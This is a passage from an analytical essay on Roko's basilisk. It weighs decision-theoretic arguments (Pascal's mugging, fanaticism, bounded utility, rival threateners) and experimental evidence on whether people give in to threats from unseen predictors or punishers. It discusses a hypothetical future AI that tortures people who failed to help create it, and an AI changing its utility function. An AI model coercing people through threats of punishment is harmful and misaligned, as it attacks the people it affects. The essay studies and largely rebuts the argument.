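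The assumption that matters most to the target is that punishing leaves the blackmailer worse off. If he enjoys punishing, he needs no commitment to do it and doesn't care whether she foresaw him, and her reputation for refusing won't deter him. She should then pay if *dH* is larger than *k*. With a price of 10 and a harm of 100, she should pay if refusing raises the chance of punishment by more than 10 percentage points. If the harm were a trillion times larger, an increase a trillion times smaller would be enough.

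## Whether a tiny chance of a vast punishment obliges a person to comply

The claim that a reasoning norm can force acausal blackmail on agents doesn't need an unusual decision theory if a larger harm can make up for a smaller probability. Most people accept that it can be worth paying to avoid a small chance of a large harm, which is why they buy insurance. If there is no limit to how bad a punishment can be, it seems that a severe enough one could justify compliance however unlikely it is. Even someone who thinks the basilisk is almost certainly nonsense would then have to comply.

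### When complying is worth the cost

Let *x* be the chance that the target suffers the punishment if she refuses, and *y* the chance that she suffers it even if she complies. Refusing has an expected cost of *xH*. Complying costs *k* for certain, plus *yH*. So she should comply only if *xH* is larger than *k* + *yH*, which is the same as

(*x* − *y*)*H* > *k*

The difference *x* − *y* is the quantity *d* used above. CDT, EDT and the policy-based theories calculate *x* and *y* differently, but each recommends complying when the inequality holds. Even FDT recommends complying if *H* is large enough, unless the blackmailer never misjudges a refuser.

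Suppose complying costs $1,000 and the punishment is as bad as losing $1 billion. The target thinks there is a 3 in a million chance that an AI will punish her if she refuses, and a 1 in a million chance that it will punish her even if she complies, perhaps because she gave too little. She then considers another possible AI, which punishes only people who gave in to blackmail.

| Chance of an AI that punishes compliers | *x* (per million) | *y* (per million) | *d* (per million) | Expected gain from complying |
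|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | $1,000 |
| 2 in a million | 3 | 3 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 4 in a million | 3 | 5 | −2 | −$3,000 |

If the punishment were a million times worse, complying would gain the target about $2 billion in the top row, still lose her $1,000 in the middle row, and lose her about $2 billion in the bottom row. A bigger threat magnifies any existing difference between *x* and *y*, but it can't create one. The target therefore has to think that complying would make punishment less likely, not just that the AI might punish her.

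### Pascal's mugging

The standard example of a tiny chance outweighing everything else is Pascal's mugging, a secular relative of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should act as if God exists because the possible reward is infinite. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again.

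The threat relies on Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can generate 3↑↑↑↑3, so naming that number hardly lowers the probability of the stranger's story. The magic powers lower it much more, but nowhere near enough to offset the size of the number. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give practically 3↑↑↑↑3.

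Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. He worried about an AI that would follow the arithmetic without such doubts, and he had no solution that satisfied him.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and offers Pascal a reward instead. Pascal gives him a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing back ten times the contents of the wallet. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, Pascal sensibly replies that the chance of this is much lower. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. After hearing this answer, the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal's expected return is 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

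Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to give promises of every size the same probability just after pointing out that larger promises are less credible. The basilisk's target can make the same mistake by settling on a probability for "a future AI punishes me" before imagining how bad the punishment could be.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) restates the mugging as a threat against an AI that wants only paperclips. Somebody who claims to control the universe threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale, and a probability of 10⁻¹² is enough to make the AI comply. The paper suggests that such an AI might want to change its utility function so that these threats no longer work. The change would protect the AI from later threats, but it doesn't show that the AI is wrong to comply while it has its present utility function.

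All these muggers speak to their victims, which gives the victims some evidence about *d*. One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. This is a weak reason to think *d* is positive. An acausal blackmailer says nothing, so the target must infer even the sign of *d* from a theory about the blackmailer's motives.

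### Arguments for fanaticism

The mugging relies on a principle called fanaticism. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, states the version that threats rely on: for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite loss such that it is better to suffer the smaller loss for certain than to face the larger loss with that probability. Expected value theory implies this if there is no limit to how bad things can be. Some philosophers also defend fanaticism without assuming expected value theory.

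*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a devil who offers a dying person a series of trades. She begins with a ticket for one more year of happy life. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. Every trade looks like an improvement, but she dies the night she has made 50,000 of them, which left her with less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

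The trades can also run the other way, with suffering. Suppose she starts with that tiny chance of 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years of misery. Each trade cuts the misery to a tenth and raises its probability by about a thousandth of its value, which again looks like an improvement. By the end, she has accepted a certain year of misery to remove a risk of misery that she would almost certainly have escaped anyway. Anyone who wants to avoid this has to reject one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements leaves her better off. Beckstead and Thomas call theories that reject such trades "timid" and those that accept the whole series "reckless".

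Timid theories also make our choices depend on places we can't affect. Suppose we can create either *N* happy lives with probability *p* or a far smaller number *n* with a far smaller probability *q*. The first option is obviously better. Then suppose a distant galaxy will contain *n* happy lives in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. Counting both places, we are choosing between a chance *p* of *N* + *n* lives and a slightly higher chance, *p* + *q*, of *n* lives. In some cases like this, a timid theory denies that the first option is better, although only our beliefs about the distant galaxy have changed.

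*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) develops this into an argument about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history we know little about. If fanaticism is false, a long shot can be better than a safe option while we are uncertain what happened there, even though it would not be better once we knew, whatever the history turned out to be. Someone could know in advance which judgement she would reach after years of archaeology, whatever she dug up, and yet be unable to make that judgement now. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism itself.

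These arguments mostly concern good outcomes. Russell thinks fanaticism about gains and fanaticism about losses naturally go together, though this is not logically inevitable. Beckstead and Thomas think their case against timidity is, if anything, stronger when applied to suffering.

### Arguments against it

The obvious objection to fanaticism is that it is unbelievable. In one of Wilkinson's examples, a donor can either save a life for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* treats this kind of case as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable.

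Russell's objection doesn't depend on intuitions about long shots. In lottery *W*, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. *W* creates 2 happy lives if this takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. Lotteries *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so *W* is better than either. If distant galaxies don't matter to our choices, then *W* here and *W* far away must be better than *X* here and *Y* far away. But *X* and *Y* can be linked by an extra coin toss. If it lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates one fewer than twice as many as *W*. If it lands tails, they swap. *X* and *Y* each keep the probabilities they had before, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of *W*.

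So the general form of the principle that distant galaxies don't matter conflicts with stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. A version of the principle restricted to lotteries with finitely many outcomes avoids the conflict and still supports fanaticism. Russell sees no justification for the restricted version except the idea behind the general one, which is false if the number of happy lives is all that matters.

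Fanatics can also lose money for nothing. In an example from Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025), a fanatic holds a ticket for a lottery that pays one more life than *W* in every outcome. Whatever finite number of lives she wins, she will think it worse than a fresh ticket for *W* and will pay $100 to swap. She foresees this and pays $50 beforehand to prevent it, although she could have kept her original ticket for free by declining every offer. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every guaranteed finite one.

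Russell is not persuaded by either of the main arguments for fanaticism but does not know whether it is true, and Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive. That is not enough to support the claim that a reasoning norm can force acausal blackmail on agents.

### The ways out and their costs

The simplest alternative is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If nothing is worse than *M*, the target has to comply only when *d* is above *k*/*M*. If the worst possible outcome is a billion times as bad as complying, she can ignore any *d* below one in a billion.

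There is a mathematical reason to bound utility. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) proves that under priors like Solomonoff's, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. Without a bound, there are hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum doesn't converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) concludes that an agent with such a prior, and an unbounded computable utility function that depends only on what it perceives, cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. Expected utility then doesn't require this agent to pay the mugger, because it doesn't rank paying against refusing. The agent could avoid this problem by considering fewer hypotheses, but de Blanc suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest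 remedy.

The drawback of a bound is that extra suffering eventually hardly counts. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this, since further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. A bound on the value of the whole world also has the odd result that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people might have only trivial value because many good things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Kosonen notes that a very large bound still allows recommendations that seem fanatical.

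One can instead ignore tiny probabilities, as Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in a letter of 1714. But whether a probability is tiny depends on how one divides up the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but the probability of each exact way those years could go is far below it. Likewise, a punishment by a future AI seems less negligible as a single possibility than when divided by date and method. Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. Even then, a risk just above the threshold matters implausibly more than one just below it.

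A third proposal is to make the prior probability of a threat fall as fast as its stakes rise. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends near-certainty that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but admits that this won't rule out every long shot and that later evidence might overturn it. A prior so small that no evidence could overcome it creates a worse problem. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5 and then snaps his fingers to produce a giant silhouette. Someone with such a small prior would still have to believe that the offer was bogus. Penalising hypotheses that need a lot of computation is no better. Yudkowsky asked whether we should then believe that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, since that would take much less computation.

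The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better-motivated penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the prior chance of being one of them should fall as that number grows. This helps against Yudkowsky's mugger but does less against the basilisk, which threatens to torture the target herself for a very long time, because that threat doesn't require her to have power over anyone else.

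In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) asks only that agents avoid stochastically dominated options. Because people are already very uncertain about how much value the world contains, this rule requires many of the ordinary gambles that expected value theory recommends. But it doesn't require gambles that depend on small enough probabilities of extreme payoffs. If the punishment is improbable enough, the target may comply or refuse, so the rule doesn't force compliance. According to Kosonen, however, the rule can sometimes still require a fanatical choice.

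Doubting fanaticism might not be enough to escape it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who deal with uncertainty about value by maximising expected utility must be reckless if they give any credence to a reckless theory. So even somebody who is almost sure that utilities are bounded could still face the basilisk's demand. But there are other ways to deal with uncertainty about value, and one could equally take the result as an objection to maximising expected utility in this way.

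### Rival threateners

The traditional reply to Pascal's wager is that there are too many possible gods. For every god who rewards believers, one can imagine a god who lets only atheists into heaven. Similarly, for every AI that would punish people for not helping it, one can imagine another that would punish them for helping.

The reply that rival threats cancel has two weaknesses. Yudkowsky pointed out that infinite stakes cancel easily because they are all the same size, whereas finite ones cancel only if the probabilities match exactly. If they don't, the tiny remaining difference determines which choice is better. Rival threats also may not cancel at all. Suppose AI A, with probability *a*, and AI B, with probability *b*, would each punish everyone who had failed to help it. Someone who helps neither risks both punishments, while someone who helps A risks only B's. So *d* is *a*, and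 she has a reason to help one of them. The threats offset each other only if B punishes people who helped A and spares people who helped nobody, in which case *d* is *a* − *b*.

A defender of the basilisk can add that we know more about these AIs than about arbitrary gods. A superintelligence may well be built on this planet within decades, by people whose aims we partly know, and almost any AI with goals would prefer to have existed sooner. An AI that punishes people for helping to create it seems much stranger. On this view, *a* is clearly larger than *b*.

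This is a good answer to the claim that *d* must be exactly zero, but it concerns what an AI would like people to have done. The target needs to know what the AI will do to them afterwards, when punishing uses up resources and she could never have told a real threat from a bluff. The known motives also give rival AIs reasons to punish. If A would be glad that people had sped up its creation, then B, built by a competing laboratory, would wish they had not. B has at least as much reason to punish A's helpers as A has to punish people who did nothing, because the helpers worked against B. An AI that wanted to discourage blackmail might also punish people for giving in.

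Roko's version is much more famous than its mirror images, but this gives the defender little support, if any. Its fame among people with little influence over AI development is very weak evidence about which AI will exist.

It is therefore hard to tell whether *d* is positive. Someone who maximises expected utility can't treat *d* as zero just because its sign is unclear. She has to average over her uncertainty and act on the result, but expected utility theory doesn't tell her what probabilities to start with. If one person thinks *a* is slightly larger than *b* and another thinks the opposite, the same norm can require the first to comply and the second to refuse.

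### If the target is already in a simulation

The post *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?* presents a variant with no acausal deal. You ask yourself whether to do everything you can to create an observer who is asking this same question and who will suffer horribly for answering no. If you answer no, you might be such an observer, created by somebody who answered yes.

The post supports this with Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random observer. It compares two hypotheses. In one, the world is as it seems, and perhaps one person in 10,000 ever considers the question. In the other, people who answered yes have filled the universe with simulated observers who are considering it. You are about 10,000 times more likely to be considering the question if the second hypothesis is true.

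The effect of a factor of 10,000 depends on the prior. If the simulation hypothesis started at one in a billion, it is now at about one in 100,000. The post also raises doubts about the method, because the same reasoning favours any hypothesis on which most observers think exactly what you are thinking, and may lead to solipsism. On another view, which the post takes from Stuart Armstrong, exactly one observer is you under either hypothesis, so your thoughts are no evidence for the simulation.

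Even if the method is right, it doesn't establish the sign of *d*. One can just as easily imagine a universe full of simulated observers who suffer if they answer *yes*, and your thoughts favour that hypothesis by the same factor of 10,000. Self-locating uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which observer you are, multiplies both sides of the comparison, so it increases the magnitude of *d* without changing its sign.

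Complying also does more harm in this variant. A person who answers yes commits herself to creating observers who will suffer if they refuse, and unless she is entirely selfish, she has to include their suffering in *k*. If everyone who could create such observers answered no, none would exist. The simulators also need a motive, and the only one that one commenter could find was the fear that somebody else is simulating them and will punish them if they don't punish people who refuse.

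### What would make compliance a requirement

If the worst possible outcome is a billion times as bad as complying, as supposed above, somebody would have to show that *d* is above one in a billion. If *x* and *y* are each around one in a million, this means telling apart two numbers that may differ by only a tenth of one percent. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of an unbuilt AI that precisely. If the chances of punishment were much higher, the difference might be easier to establish, but that would require evidence about how such AIs behave, and so far there are only arguments about what would suit them.

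Without a limit, any positive *d* is enough if *H* is large enough. But *H* has to be a punishment that the AI might really inflict, and its probability can't shrink as fast as the imagined harm grows. The defender would also need a prior under which the expected utilities converge, and an answer to people who reject fanaticism.

A fanatic who accepted all this would still have to compare paying the AI with other uses of the money. If tiny chances of vast outcomes count in favour of paying, they also count in favour of funding research that might let blissful lives continue forever, or of reducing the risk of human extinction. Then *k* is no longer a moderate sum, because it includes the expected value of the best long shot she gives up. If one of these has any chance of an infinite payoff, then on a reckless theory it is better than avoiding any finite punishment. Expected utility theory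 would require her to comply only if paying the AI were better than every other use of her money.

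## Experiments on how people respond to threats, predictors and small risks

The irrationality claim is about how people behave, so experiments can bear on it directly. Nobody seems to have published one on acausal blackmail. The closest thing is a commenter's suggestion, in the LessWrong discussion *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, to sketch the code of a utility-maximising agent that reasons its way into the beliefs the blackmail requires, but that would provide evidence about programs rather than people.

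Testing people is awkward, because telling subjects about a punisher delivers the threat. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) put people in a position a little like Alice's. Subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that they knew were playing Grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the human defects once and then defects for the rest of the game. Take the prisoner's dilemma payoffs given earlier, and let δ be the chance that another round follows. Someone who always cooperates earns 10/(1 − δ) dollars on average, and someone who always defects earns 15 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is better when δ is above 5/14, or about 36 percent. A subject who cooperates in a long game is therefore calculating correctly, so evidence of a flaw has to come from cases where giving in is harder to justify.

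### Acting for the sake of good news

A target who pays a causally isolated blackmailer acts as if her choice could change something already settled, and people sometimes act this way. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in cold water before and after exercise. Between the two trials, they told some students that people with a higher tolerance of cold after exercise tend to live longer, and told the others the reverse. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), *Self-deception as self-signalling*, the cover story concerned an inborn heart condition and included charts of how long people with each type of heart lived. On the second trial, most students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told went with a longer life, although nothing they did in the water could change the heart they were born with.

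In a second experiment, 315 undergraduates read one of two theories about which voters decide the margin of an election. A single vote had the same effect under both theories, but only one let the students imagine that by voting they could induce like-minded people to vote too. More of the students who read that theory said they would vote. This experiment is closer to acausal reasoning than the cold-water experiment because it involves other people who decide alike, but it measured only what the students said they would do.

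Mijović-Prelec and Prelec model such behaviour by adding a second kind of utility to the ordinary kind. In simplified notation, the value of an act *x* is:

*V*(*x*) = *u*(*x*) + λ Σ *v*(θ) P(θ | *x*)

Here *u*(*x*) is the ordinary value of the act, θ is a hidden fact about the person, *v*(θ) is how good it would be to discover that fact, and λ is the weight the person gives to such news. Someone with λ = 0 ignores the news, as CDT recommends, while someone with λ = 1 counts it in full, much as a follower of EDT would.

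Suppose that paying the blackmailer would lower a target's estimate of the chance of punishment by *n*, even though paying has no effect on whether she is punished. She pays if λ*nH* is larger than *k*, where λ is the weight she gives to good news, *H* is the threatened harm and *k* is the cost of paying. A small λ could therefore be enough if *H* is enormous.

This is less useful to a blackmailer than it looks, because the model applies to hidden facts about oneself, such as the state of one's heart, and a future AI's policy is not such a fact. Also, *n* may be negative, since refusing is better news than giving in if the AI threatens only people it expects to give in. The bias strengthens whatever the target already believes about what her choice reveals, so it can push her toward giving in or toward refusing.

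The effect also seems to need some room for self-deception. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, ran four experiments with a dot-tracking task. They asked people to go as quickly as they could and told them that speed was a sign of either above-average or below-average intelligence. People deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, not when it gave precise values. Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, argue that people normally treat their own choices as interventions from outside, as CDT does. In the first two of their four experiments, participants based their choices on the scenario's underlying causal structure.

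Nobody gets precise feedback about the basilisk, so the vagueness that self-deception requires is present. But the tendency to self-deception goes away when people see exact figures, so it is unlikely to make giving in inevitable.

### Choosing in front of a predictor

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that people cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know the other player's move than when they did. Players cooperated 3 percent of the time when they knew that their opponent had competed, 16 percent when they knew that the opponent had cooperated, and 37 percent when they didn't know. This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if you would make the same choice however some fact turned out, you should also make it while you are unsure of the fact. Shafir and Tversky discuss the pattern as "quasi-magical thinking",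 in which people act as if they could influence the other player's move without believing that they can.

At the end of the session, 40 participants faced a version of Newcomb's problem. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) reproduces the instructions, which told participants that a program developed at MIT had analyzed their earlier answers and predicted their final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 or nothing. As evidence of the program's accuracy, the instructions stated that 92 percent of people who took only Box B had found 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of people who took both boxes. At those rates, taking only Box B returned 230 points on average and taking both returned 62.5. Sixty-five percent of the participants took only Box B.

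Neal doubts that this was a true Newcomb problem, because no such program existed, the stakes were around a dollar, and the participants spent little time deliberating. But belief in a predictor was not absurd, since Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have predicted about 70 percent of the final choices. Neal thinks this figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people. Still, with these payoffs EDT favors taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 54 percent, so one cannot call the majority irrational without first settling the dispute between CDT and EDT.

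A much larger experiment makes it easier to argue that people are being irrational. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four preregistered studies with 1,305 people. In the main task, Box A held $1 and Box B held $3 or nothing. Some participants heard that an AI had already predicted their choice and filled Box B only if it expected them to take that box alone. Others heard that a random device had determined Box B's contents. Naito and Shirado didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and no AI had actually predicted anything. In the third study, participants imagined themselves in everyday situations with the same structure, and the comparison cases had no predictor.

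| | Gave up the sure gain, no predictor | Gave up the sure gain, AI predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (200 people) | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Study 2 (601 people), no interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 45.0% |
| Study 2, interaction beforehand | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| Study 3 (303 people), imagined situations | 10.6% | 26.7% |

Over the first two studies, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. In the interactive version, a chatbot questioned people for eight turns about an expensive purchase, their attitude to luck and how they handle regret. It was instructed to end by telling them it knew what they would do next. The conversation had no more effect than just mentioning an AI.

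Participants in Study 2 guessed that the AI would match their choice about 62 percent of the time on average. That is too low to justify taking one box even under EDT. If the predictor is right with probability *q*, one box is worth 3*q* dollars and both are worth 1 + 3(1 − *q*), so one box is the better choice under EDT only when *q* is above two thirds. At 62 percent, one box is worth $1.86 and both are worth $2.14. Some participants must have guessed well above the average, but one-boxers' guesses did not differ significantly from two-boxers'. Naito and Shirado decline to call one-boxing irrational in itself, since evidential reasoning can support it, but many of the one-boxers apparently gave estimates too low to support their choice.

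*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a post about a poll on the problem, suggests that people who take one box may also be hedging between decision theories. But hedging explains much less when the stakes are $3 against $1 than when they are $1 million against $1,000.

These studies are probably the best evidence that people will give something up because of what a hidden agent has already concluded about them. One of the three imagined situations comes fairly close to a penalty. A company has interviewed you and already decided whether to make you an offer, and it rejects anyone it predicts will interview elsewhere. An equally attractive company invites you to interview, and you choose whether to decline. Nobody has told you to decline, and declining can't affect the first company's decision. Across the three situations, people made the choice corresponding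 to taking one box 26.7 percent of the time when the predictor was an AI and 36.6 percent when it was a human expert.

People who scored higher on AI literacy were somewhat more likely to take one box, as were people who liked taking risks. Beliefs about free will made no difference. It is a little worrying that knowing more about AI offered no protection, since the people who hear about the basilisk tend to be interested in AI.

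Experience weakened the effect. In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result of each. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, those who took only one box found it empty each time, and the share taking one box fell to 30.6 percent by the last round. This was still twice the share in Study 2's random condition. A target of acausal blackmail never gets such feedback, so she may be unable to learn from her mistake.

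If real targets complied at these rates, a blackmailer might well profit. In Baumann's example, threatening everybody was worthwhile once more than a third of targets complied. But in all four studies, most people kept the guaranteed gain when facing an AI predictor. They were also deciding about a dollar or an imaginary job, and the researchers had assured them that the prediction existed and determined the outcome. The basilisk's target has no such assurance and is asked to give up much more.

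### Threats that people can see

Bargaining experiments test whether people give in to pressure when they know who is applying it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cares only about money would accept any positive offer. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers in their 2004 meta-analysis, *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*. On average, proposers offered 40 percent of the money and responders rejected 16 percent of the offers.

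Responders who reject an offer give up money to defy the proposer. That impulse works against compliance, and an unfair demand backed by a threat of torture ought to provoke it strongly, but it weakens as defiance costs more. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues used much larger sums, elicited many low offers, and found that rejection rates approached zero as the stakes rose. Someone who would reject an insulting share of $10 might accept the same share of a year's income, and the basilisk's threatened harm is far larger than either.

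Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is closer to blackmail, because the extortioner keeps up the pressure over many rounds. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that one player can force a fixed relationship between the two players' average scores. With the payoffs used above, in which mutual defection pays $1 each, an extortioner can ensure that

(extortioner's average − 1) = χ × (opponent's average − 1)

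for a chosen χ above 1. Take χ = 3. An opponent who always defects gets $1 a round, and so does the extortioner. An opponent who always cooperates gets about $4.86 a round, while the extortioner gets about $12.57. Giving in completely is the best the opponent can do for herself, and it also gives the extortioner the most.

*Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) matched people with computer programs that were either extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs outscored every one of their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate programs, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the programs' earnings even more.

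*Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wang et al., 2016) reported nearly the opposite result. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate programs did better than the generous ones. Once people had learned how the game worked, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs got a higher average payoff than they would have from mutual cooperation.

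A natural reading is that people resist to teach the other player a lesson, and see less point in resisting a machine that can't learn. If so, human stubbornness may be a weak defence against an acausal blackmailer with a fixed policy, which can't be taught either. But the players in Wang's experiment learned to give in because they saw their scores improve when they did, and a target who gives in to the basilisk never sees any improvement. Giving in to a fixed extortioner also doesn't look irrational, since it earned those players more money, while people who resisted on principle lost money.

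### Small chances of something dreadful

A person who ignores how unlikely a punishment is might comply on the strength of its horror alone. The classic evidence for such neglect comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful electric shock, or of losing $20. The median answers were:

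| | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

For the money, the price rose roughly in line with the probability, but for the shock, a chance 99 times as large raised the price by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee attribute this difference to emotion. When an outcome arouses intense feelings, people react strongly to the mere possibility of it and then give little attention to how probable it is.

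Of the biases considered here, this one looks most like what the irrationality claim requires. It pushes people towards compliance, and a blackmailer who can't make punishment more likely could exploit it by making the punishment more horrible.

It is unclear how robust the effect is. The same paper reported that a kiss from a favourite film star appealed to people more, compared with $50 in cash, when each was a 1 percent chance than when each was certain. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) retested this as one of 28 published findings, using 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, with about half of the samples taking each test. It reproduced 15 of the findings, but not this one. The difference was small but significant, and in the opposite direction, with an odds ratio of 0.87. The entry for *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* in FORRT's online atlas of replications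 lists this as the paper's only replication. The test used pleasant outcomes, so it doesn't refute the finding about shocks, but it does undermine the general theory meant to explain both.

Even if the shock result is sound, 1 percent is far higher than the probabilities that defenders of the basilisk have to work with. People also differ in how they respond to very unlikely losses. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey sold insurance against losses in the laboratory for their 1993 paper *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*. When the loss was unlikely, the bids fell into two groups. Some people offered nothing, apparently treating the risk as zero, and others offered far more than the expected loss. If people split in much the same way over the basilisk, a few would worry about the blackmailer's threat and many would ignore it.

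People in the shock experiment put a price on removing the risk entirely, but complying with the basilisk would still leave some risk of punishment. Even people in the anxious group may therefore feel almost as threatened after complying as before, if they react to the possibility of torture and hardly notice the odds.

### Punishers nobody has seen

Many people already believe in an agent that watches them and punishes disobedience, and the agent doesn't have to send each of them a message. Some also seem to believe in punishment without a particular punisher. The economist Ayala Arad studied a form of magical thinking in which people feel that if they ask for too much when the outcome is uncertain, the universe may punish them by making the outcome they want less likely. Such a belief would lead people to ask for less even though nobody has demanded anything. This is closer to acausal blackmail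 than the ultimatum game is, but the only sacrifice is a more modest request.

For their 2016 paper *Moralistic Gods, Supernatural Punishment, and the Expansion of Human Sociality*, Purzycki and colleagues had 591 people in eight communities around the world divide coins by following the roll of a die. Nobody else could see the roll, so it was easy to cheat. The more punitive and knowledgeable people thought their moralistic god was, the more coins they gave to distant strangers of the same religion. The researchers could measure people's beliefs but not assign them, so some other difference between the believers may explain part of the pattern.

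Experiments that remind people of religion can get closer to cause and effect. In the 2016 meta-analysis *Religious Priming*, Shariff, Willard and colleagues pooled 93 of them. In the 25 that measured generosity, honesty and similar behaviour, the average effect was small, at 0.27 standard deviations. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, about 61 percent of the people who got a reminder would score above the average person who didn't, compared with 50 percent if reminders did nothing. Van Elk and colleagues had reported in 2015 that one common correction for publication bias removes the effect, while another leaves some of it. The reminders also concern religion in general, and fear of punishment is only one way they might work.

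So belief in an unseen punisher probably does make people more likely to do what the punisher wants, but not by much. The meta-analysis also found no reliable effect of the reminders on people who weren't religious. Believers usually grow up among people who share their belief, whereas a target of the basilisk has to be convinced by an argument, and most of the first readers of Roko's argument weren't convinced.

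## Records of real extortion and of people frightened by the basilisk

Most subjects in these experiments had little at stake. Victims of real extortion can lose a business or a relative, and there are records of how often they pay. The records on the basilisk itself are fewer and messier, and are mostly forum posts, one survey and some press reporting.

### How often victims of extortion pay

The best figures on real extortion are for ransomware, in which attackers encrypt an organisation's files, or copy them and threaten to publish them, and demand money. *The State of Ransomware 2025*, a survey by the security company Sophos, covered 3,400 organisations that had been attacked in the past year. Of those that had data encrypted, 49 percent paid, down from 56 percent a year earlier. Coveware, a company that negotiates for victims, reported a larger fall among its own cases, from 85 percent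 at the start of 2019 to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

Neither figure covers all victims. Sophos's 49 percent leaves out organisations that stopped the attack before losing access to anything. Coveware's clients have all hired professional help, and some of them had files stolen but not encrypted. Both companies also sell services to victims. An academic survey by Simoiu, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), *"I was told to buy a software or lose my computer. I ignored it"*, questioned a representative sample of 1,180 American adults and found a far lower payment rate. Ransomware had hit 2 to 3 percent of them within a year, the average demand was $530, and about 4 percent of those affected paid. So few people paid that the rate is very imprecise, but people plausibly give up a home computer more readily than a hospital gives up its records.

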